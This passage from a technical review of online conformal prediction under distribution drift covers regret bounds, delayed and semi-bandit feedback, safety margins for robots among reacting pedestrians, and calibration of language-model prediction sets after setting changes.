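For abrupt changes, m is N + 1 and ε is about √((N + 1)/T), which gives √((N + 1)T). For smooth drift, each switch between the distributions uses up part of the permitted total K. The hardest choice has K^(2/3) T^(1/3) blocks, which gives K^(1/3) T^(2/3). In the forecasting example, this choice has about ten blocks of roughly 960 steps each. The block length equals the best window length, Δ^(−2/3), because both depend on how long it takes to detect a change of a given size.

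The upper and lower bounds thus match up to logarithmic factors, but they give little information about the size of the regret. Over 10,000 steps in the forecasting example, the lower bound with the proof's constants is about 2, while the window calculation suggests an actual regret of roughly 100.

In the four simulations described earlier, DriftOCP roughly matched the best step size. The researchers estimated the coverage at every step from 500 fresh simulated outcomes, which they could do only because they knew the distribution. They did not compare DriftOCP with the adaptive window of Han and colleagues.

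### Models that keep learning

DriftOCP requires a score function that does not depend on the data stream. A second version, DriftOCP-full, retrains the model and uses full conformal prediction. In each round, it trains on all cases from earlier rounds plus the candidate outcome, but takes calibration scores only from the preceding round. Old data can therefore still improve the model, even if they no longer represent the current errors.

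Reusing the same cases for training and calibration makes the scores depend on one another. To limit this dependence, Liang and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one of m training examples changes any prediction by at most L₂/m, for some constant L₂. They also assume that the density of the outcome given the input is at most L₁, so that a small change in the prediction changes the interval's coverage only slightly. The regret bounds then have the same form as before, with L₁L₂ + 1 in place of 1 and total variation between the data distributions in place of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the scores.

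A model that always predicts the average of past outcomes is stable if the outcomes lie between 0 and B, because replacing one of m outcomes changes the average by at most B/m. If the outcomes are unbounded, one extreme value can move the average arbitrarily far. A nearest-neighbour model isn't stable either, because its forecast at a given input may depend entirely on a single example.

The lower bound for this more general setting needs a restriction on the shape of the prediction sets. Suppose a forecaster divides the temperature scale into intervals of a tenth of a degree and includes the first nine tenths of each. If the density of the temperature is smooth, her set covers about 90% of outcomes every day, even as the distribution changes, so she has almost no regret without having learned anything. Liang and colleagues exclude this strategy by allowing each set to consist of at most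 K′ intervals. For a fixed K′, the upper and lower bounds again match up to logarithmic factors if the stability constants are moderate.

They tested the full version on linear regression with ten inputs over 10,000 steps. The mean or the spread of the inputs changed abruptly at steps 3333 and 6667. One model learned throughout by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients slightly after each example. Another was a ridge regression fitted once to 100 examples. The third method used only the absolute outcome as the score, without the inputs. In the graphs, the model that kept learning had the narrowest intervals and, after some early errors, stable coverage near 90%. The fixed model's intervals were wider, and its coverage fluctuated more after the changes.

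The difference in width comes from error in the estimated coefficients, which can be calculated roughly. With 100 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, the ten coefficients have a combined error of about 0.33. This error has little effect on the forecasts while the inputs have a standard deviation of 1. When the inputs' standard deviation rises to 10, the forecast errors become about 3.5 times as large as the noise alone, and recalibration can only widen the intervals to match.

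Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to this test. The inputs are normally distributed and thus unbounded, and the learning steps shrink like 1/√t, so replacing the latest example can change the model by more than order 1/t. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives another result for models trained in sequence on independent data. If most past distributions are close to the test distribution in total variation, its method has nearly the same coverage as without drift.

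### When successive errors are correlated

Independence is often unrealistic for time series because forecast errors can be correlated. Today's error may resemble yesterday's because the same weather system is still in place or the model still lacks the same variable. If the errors are independent of the inputs and of one another, the scores are independent even when the inputs are correlated.

Suppose the errors always have a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but each is 0.99 times the previous one plus a little noise. There is no drift, and an interval with half-width 1.645 has 90% coverage in the long run. But today's interval is almost certain to contain the outcome if yesterday's error was 1 degree, and has only about a 1% chance of containing it if yesterday's error was 2 degrees. The gap between the target and the coverage given the past averages about 0.17 per step, almost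 as large as for the strategy that returns either the empty set or everything. If the errors were independent, the same interval would have no regret.

Correlation also undermines the calculations used to choose the window and raise alarms. In this series, 1000 scores contain about as much information about the 90% threshold as 14 independent ones. The coverage of a threshold computed from 1000 days therefore varies by about 8 percentage points, instead of the 1 point expected with independent scores. An error of 2.1 degrees shrinks on average only to about 1.7 degrees in 20 days, so 20 misses in a row can easily occur without drift, which is enough to trigger an alarm in DriftOCP.

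The general theorem in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* does not require independence. Its bound uses the total variation distance between the whole sequence of scores and the same sequence after a swap. In the correlated series, a swap is easy to detect because it places an unrelated score between two neighbours that are nearly equal. The distance is at least 0.6 for scores far from the end, so the bound guarantees almost nothing with most of the weight on those scores. The electricity records probably contain some correlation of this kind, since they are only half an hour apart within each morning. Recency weights still gave 89% average coverage on them, but this average doesn't show whether coverage was right at each moment.

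Liang and colleagues leave correlated data with drift as an open problem. They cite earlier results for split conformal prediction on sequences whose dependence fades with time, but those results concern average coverage and typically assume that the distribution doesn't drift.

If the correlation between errors follows a pattern, the user can include it in the forecast. Adding 0.99 times yesterday's error to today's forecast leaves independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.14. An interval with a half-width of 0.23 then has 90% coverage every day, whereas the interval that ignores the correlation is seven times as wide and has 90% coverage only on average. To check for remaining correlation, the user can count how often one miss follows another. With independent errors and correct 90% sets, this happens after a tenth of misses, compared with nearly nine tenths in the correlated series.

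## Late, missing and self-influenced labels in robots and language models

An online method can correct its prediction sets only if it observes the outcomes. A forecaster who predicts a week ahead waits a week for each outcome. A search tool can record which document a user wanted only if it listed that document. A robot's own movements change the behaviour it predicts.

### When outcomes arrive late

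Suppose the forecaster issues each prediction d days ahead, so that d = 1 is the ordinary case. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* studies the update

α_{t+d} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With d = 7, the result for one Monday affects only the following Monday, so the working error rate splits into seven separate rates, one for each day of the week. Each follows the ordinary update with one outcome a week. The coverage proof applies to each rate, and adding the seven results makes the bound seven times as large. For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 1267/T instead of 181/T, or 12.7 percentage points after 10,000 days. As before, most of this bound allows for coverage above the target. Misses can exceed a tenth of the days by at most 7 × 20.9, or 146, so coverage over the 10,000 days is at least 88.5%.

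The split also slows the response to a shift. When the standard deviation of the forecast errors doubled overnight, a single rate without delay took about 86 days to fall from 0.1 to 0.01, whereas seven separate rates take 86 weeks.

The forecaster can instead keep one rate and update it whenever an outcome arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) analyses a method of this kind and shows that a delay of d lets the rate rise above 1 by at most dγα. A similar argument shows that the rate never drops below −dγ(1 − α) under the ordinary update, because new sets can't miss once the rate is below zero, though up to d − 1 misses from earlier sets may still arrive. With d = 7 and γ = 0.005, keeping one rate allows 26 excess misses instead of 146, and adjusting to the doubled standard deviation takes about 90 days. A large step is riskier, though. With γ = 0.05,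 seven misses from sets already issued take the rate from 0.1 to about −0.2.

The effect of a delay depends on how long past errors remain informative. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* tests this in simulations with delays of 1 to 40 steps, using the seven-way split. With a 90% target, an interval's score is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the outcome, so lower is better. When errors were independent, the score was 4.15 and the delay made no difference. When each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus noise, the score at a one-step delay was about 2.3, although coverage was only 83% to 86%. This advantage generally disappeared once the delay was as long as the correlation between errors takes to fall to 37%, which is about 20 steps if each error is 0.95 times the previous one plus noise.

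Dividing errors by the expected volatility also becomes less useful as the delay grows. In the simulations, it helped when the delay was short compared with how long volatility persisted. At longer delays it made the intervals worse, because volatility on the target day no longer resembled volatility on the day of the forecast.

Following every open case until its outcome arrives can take a lot of resources. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore considers a system that must choose which predictions to follow up and for how long. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the learner receives an outcome only if it requests it. The method handles delays by running several copies of its algorithm in turn, much like the seven weekday rates.

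### When a miss hides the answer

*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) considers a tool that returns a set of documents in response to a question. If the right document is in the set, the user selects it. Otherwise the user reports only that the search failed. Semi-bandit feedback means that the true outcome becomes known only when the prediction set contains it.

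Because the recorded scores are all below the threshold, each recalibration on them lowers coverage. If the threshold is the 90% quantile of all scores, the highest tenth is never recorded, so the 90% quantile of the recorded scores is only the 81% quantile of all scores. Using it as the new threshold lowers coverage to 81%, and recalibrating on the next round's records lowers it to 73%.

Ge and colleagues avoid this by approaching the right threshold from above. For a run of T steps, their method works as follows:

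1. Start with an infinite threshold, so that the set contains every label.
2. After a hit, record the true score. After a miss, record the current threshold in its place.
3. After t steps, take the quantile of the recorded scores at level 1 − α + √(ln T / t). If this level exceeds 1, the quantile is infinite.
4. Lower the threshold to this quantile if it is below the current threshold. Never raise it.

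As long as the threshold is not too low, every unseen score lies above the correct quantile, so the method needs only the number of unseen scores, not their values. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − 2/T the threshold is never too low, and every set in the run has at least the target coverage. This is a much stronger guarantee than one on long-run average coverage.

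However, the prediction sets are large at the beginning. For T = 10,000 and a 90% target, the method returns every label for about the first 920 inputs. Even at the end, it is set for roughly 93% coverage.

In tests on image classification, document search and auction prices, each with 10,000 steps and a 90% target, the method kept its coverage and never set the threshold too low. Adaptive conformal inference, with calibration scores updated only after hits, had coverage below the target in all three. This is surprising, because its long-run coverage proof holds for any scores, including a biased selection, and limits the shortfall to about one percentage point at the step sizes considered. The implementation probably did not return every label when the working error rate fell below zero. If it used the largest recorded score instead, hits alone could never raise the threshold.

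Quantile tracking avoids the problem because its update uses only whether the set missed the label. Its long-run guarantee therefore still holds under semi-bandit feedback, even with drift, if the scores are bounded. Ge and colleagues object that its speed depends heavily on the scale of the scores. In their tests, a version with decaying steps reached the target coverage more slowly than their own method.

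Their method isn't suitable for drift, however, because its threshold can only fall. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution. Its method chooses at random from a grid of thresholds, favouring those that have done well. After a hit, the true label shows how every threshold would have done, while a miss implies that every lower threshold would also have missed.

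On ImageNet, with a score function that changed over 50,000 steps, the miss rate approached the 15% target. The sets were larger than those of MVP, the multivalid method, which saw every label. Yang and colleagues also state a long-run coverage guarantee, but their upper bound on the excess miss rate includes a term that, by definition, simplifies to the excess miss rate itself. The bound therefore doesn't limit the misses, and only experiments support the method.

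### When a robot's plan changes how others move

Suppose a self-driving car records pedestrians while driving slowly and finds that 90% of them stay within one metre of their predicted paths. It then plans a faster route that keeps just over a metre away from those paths. Pedestrians react to the faster car, so the records no longer show how they move. New records give a new safety distance and a new plan, and pedestrians react to that plan too. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, meaning one that the system's own controller causes, and looks for a safety distance at which the cycle settles.

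Online adjustment keeps its long-run guarantee even when the prediction sets influence the outcomes, because its proof allows for this. But nine safe plans don't make up for one that causes a collision, so a self-driving car needs a guarantee for each plan.

In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) bound the shift caused by a change of plan by limiting how strongly people can react. They assume that a small change in the car's position and controls changes a pedestrian's next position by at most a proportional amount. From these limits they derive a constant β such that, if no control input changes by more than c, a pedestrian with the same intentions is never more than βc from where they would have been under the previous plan. The distribution shift therefore stays within an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius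 βc.

The car proceeds in episodes:

1. Start with a safety distance that is known to be sufficient for the first plan, such as two metres.
2. Drive repeatedly with the current plan and record the pedestrians' paths. The score of a run is the largest distance between the predicted and the actual path.
3. Take a quantile of these scores, using Vovk's correction so that coverage holds for most sets of recordings.
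4. Add β times the size of the next change of plan. The result is the new safety distance.

If the quantile in step 3 is 1.2 metres and the next plan can move a pedestrian by at most 0.3 metres, the new distance is 1.5 metres. The 0.3 metres depends on the new plan, which depends on the distance, so the car has to choose the plan and the distance together.

The constant β can be very large for long plans. Suppose each step of the new plan can push a pedestrian one centimetre off the old path, and an existing deviation can grow by 10% per step. After 50 steps, the worst-case deviation is 11.6 metres. Real pedestrians don't behave this way, but a guarantee based only on these limits has to allow for a deviation that large. The car also fixes all its controls before each run, so the plan can't respond to what a pedestrian does during the run.

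*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares this approach with two alternatives. One recalibrates repeatedly and converges to a stable point under certain conditions, but doesn't guarantee coverage after each update. The other adjusts the scores and thresholds online, and guarantees only long-run average coverage. The paper itself extends the sensitivity bounds to teams of robots.

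### Generating calibration data for new traffic conditions

Rahaman and colleagues consider shifts with outside causes, such as heavier traffic or worse visibility, and leave shifts caused by reactions to the robot for future work. They assume the robot can observe some quantity that describes current conditions. They train a diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to produce the prediction errors typical of given conditions. The robot can then generate calibration scores for the traffic it meets.

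Generated scores differ from real ones, so the planner adds a robust correction. It centres the ball on scores generated for current conditions rather than on old data, which allows a smaller radius. The experiments use only an ∞-Wasserstein ball, so they don't show how well a robot would drive with the paper's f-divergence or Lévy–Prokhorov corrections.

The score is the largest prediction error over all obstacles, time steps and look-ahead periods, with each error divided by its typical size. A single threshold thus covers an entire run. The simulated robot drives along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. There are ten environments with changed speeds and destinations, of which five supplied training data for the diffusion model and five were new to it. The robot recognises its environment from the obstacles' average sideways speed. Rahaman and colleagues compared four planners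 with a 90% target:

| Calibration scores | Robust margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From one fixed environment | None | Frequent collisions when the robot planned only once |
| Generated for current conditions | None | Some collisions remained |
| Generated for current conditions | Estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety, target coverage reached |
| Generated for current conditions | From a bound on the diffusion model's error | Near-perfect safety, target coverage reached |

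The exact safety rates appear only in a graph. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate alone is weak evidence that the prediction sets are right.

Estimating the margin from test data requires some real trajectories from the same conditions, or from similar conditions if the robot has none. The other margin uses the bound on the diffusion model's error, which limits the root-mean-square distance between the generated and real errors, but an ∞-Wasserstein correction requires a limit on the largest distance. The fourth planner's guarantee therefore doesn't strictly follow from the bound, although the planner did well in the simulation.

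Planning took 42 milliseconds per step without generated data, and up to half a second with the 500 to 1000 generated samples that were enough for 90% coverage. A planner that needed half a second could not replan at every simulated time step, which lasts only an eighth of a second, though Rahaman and colleagues consider these planning times fast enough for real-time use.

### What a language model's prediction set contains

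A multiple-choice question is an ordinary classification task whose labels are the answer options. Free text needs a different construction. One approach splits the model's answer into separate claims, assigns each a confidence score, and deletes every claim scoring at or below a cutoff.

To calibrate the cutoff, a fact-checker marks each claim in a set of example answers as true or false. An answer's score is the highest confidence among its false claims. For example, if an answer contains claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and only the third is false, its score is 0.7. The cutoff is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. If the next answer is exchangeable with the examples, the cutoff removes all of its false claims with probability at least 1 − α. Deleting every claim would also achieve this, so users need to check how many true claims remain.

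The feedback here is the reverse of that in document search. If a false claim remains in the filtered answer, a checker can find the score, which is the highest confidence among the false claims. Otherwise, the checker learns only that the score is at or below the cutoff. Quantile tracking could still adjust the cutoff, because it needs only hits and misses, but someone has to check the answers.

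New topics can break the calibration because a model may be just as confident about them but wrong more often. A confidence cutoff of 0.7 might remove all false claims from 90% of answers about geography but from far fewer answers about medicine. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem. A new model version can also change the claims and their confidences, even if users ask the same questions.

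### Coverage after a change of settings

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) shows that coverage can collapse even if the questions and the trained model stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser changed two settings that operators often adjust, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely answers.

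The study covers eight small models with up to 7 billion parameters, four multiple-choice and classification benchmarks, and 12 combinations of settings. The score was 1 minus the probability of the label, the target was 90%, and the results are averages over three random splits. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5 in use, coverage was:

| Calibration settings | Coverage |
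|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different, average | 63.9% |
| Different, worst case | 50.8% |

Suppose a question has two options and the model prefers the wrong one. At a temperature of 2, it might give the correct option a probability of 27%, for a score of 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model would give it 1.8%, for a score of 0.98. If calibration at a temperature of 2 set the threshold at 0.9, the prediction set would include the correct option at that temperature but exclude it at 0.5.

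The losses were concentrated at low temperatures, and coarse quantization made them worse. But the effect varied between models and benchmarks, and some mismatches caused only a mild loss or even too much coverage, so a user can't apply one standard correction.

An f-divergence ball large enough for these changes would require many calibration examples. For coverage to fall from 90% to 63.9%, the KL divergence of the new scores from the old ones must be at least 0.24. A ball with this radius requires a level of 0.9965 and about 290 calibration examples. For the worst case, the radius must be at least 0.49, which requires about 3600 examples.

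Doula and Mühlhäuser propose calibrating separately for each combination of settings on a list and using the highest threshold. This is valid for every listed combination, like a union over known sources. A second method uses the model's output to infer which combinations are plausible, then takes the highest threshold among those. Its sets can be even larger, because it must divide the permitted error rate between inferring the settings and covering the label.

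If the operator knows the new settings, they can recalibrate on multiple-choice questions without any new labels. The correct answers don't change, so the operator can run the new configuration on the old calibration questions and recompute the scores. This also works for a new model version. It doesn't work for claim filtering, because a new model writes new claims that someone has to check.

The evidence on language models is limited. The audit measures how much a mismatch reduces coverage, but it tests neither f-divergence balls nor online updates, and it leaves out free text. Its results don't show how coverage would change in much larger models.

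### Starting with a ball and learning from outcomes

It is natural to set the initial level with a divergence ball, which needs no new outcomes, and then update it with an online method, which needs no radius. With a KL radius of 0.01 and a 90% target, the adjusted level is 0.937, so the online method starts at a working error rate of 0.063. Until the first outcome arrives, every set has at least 90% coverage if the shift is within the ball. The online method's long-run guarantee still holds because its proof allows any starting value. With γ = 0.005, starting at 0.063 instead of 0.1 reduces the largest possible number of excess misses from 20.9 to 13.5.

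But the guarantee over the ball no longer holds once the updates begin. A run of 74 hits raises the working error rate from 0.063 back to 0.1, and the worst shift in the ball may come after that.

The user can keep both guarantees by computing a robust threshold and an online threshold at every step and using the larger one. The online method has to count the misses of its own set, not of the combined one. Coverage is at least 90% at every step where the distribution lies in the ball, because the combined set contains the robust set. The combined set misses only when the online set does, so its misses exceed a tenth of the steps by at most 20.9, whatever happens to the data. This also works with semi-bandit feedback, since the true label is hidden only when both sets have missed it. The disadvantage is that the sets are never smaller than the robust ones, even when it is clear from the outcomes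 that nothing has changed.

Smaller sets require an assumption about what happens after the first shift. If a new hospital differs from the old one but is itself stable, nine new outcomes are enough for ordinary conformal prediction at a 90% target, and the robust sets from the f-divergence ball are needed only until then. But with so few outcomes, the standard deviation of training-conditional coverage is nine percentage points, so it may be wise to keep the robust sets for longer. It is safer to fix the time of the switch beforehand, because choosing it after seeing the outcomes could bias the coverage.

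If the distribution keeps changing, the user can keep recentering the ball on recent data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do this with a transport margin. They recalibrate on the latest runs and then allow only for the next change of plan. The same idea works with an f-divergence ball. Suppose the standard deviation of forecast errors rises by 10% at the start of every year and is constant in between. The KL divergence from one year's errors to the next is then always 0.0097, but after seven years the divergence from the original errors is 0.73. A forecaster who recalibrates each year on the previous year's outcomes needs a radius of only 0.0097, and her intervals are about 3% wider than necessary.

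If the scores are independent, Cauchois and colleagues' finite-sample theorem guarantees the coverage of these intervals in each year separately, up to a small correction for the calibration size. She still has to assume that no single year brings a larger change, and she has to wait for a year's worth of outcomes before she can use the intervals.
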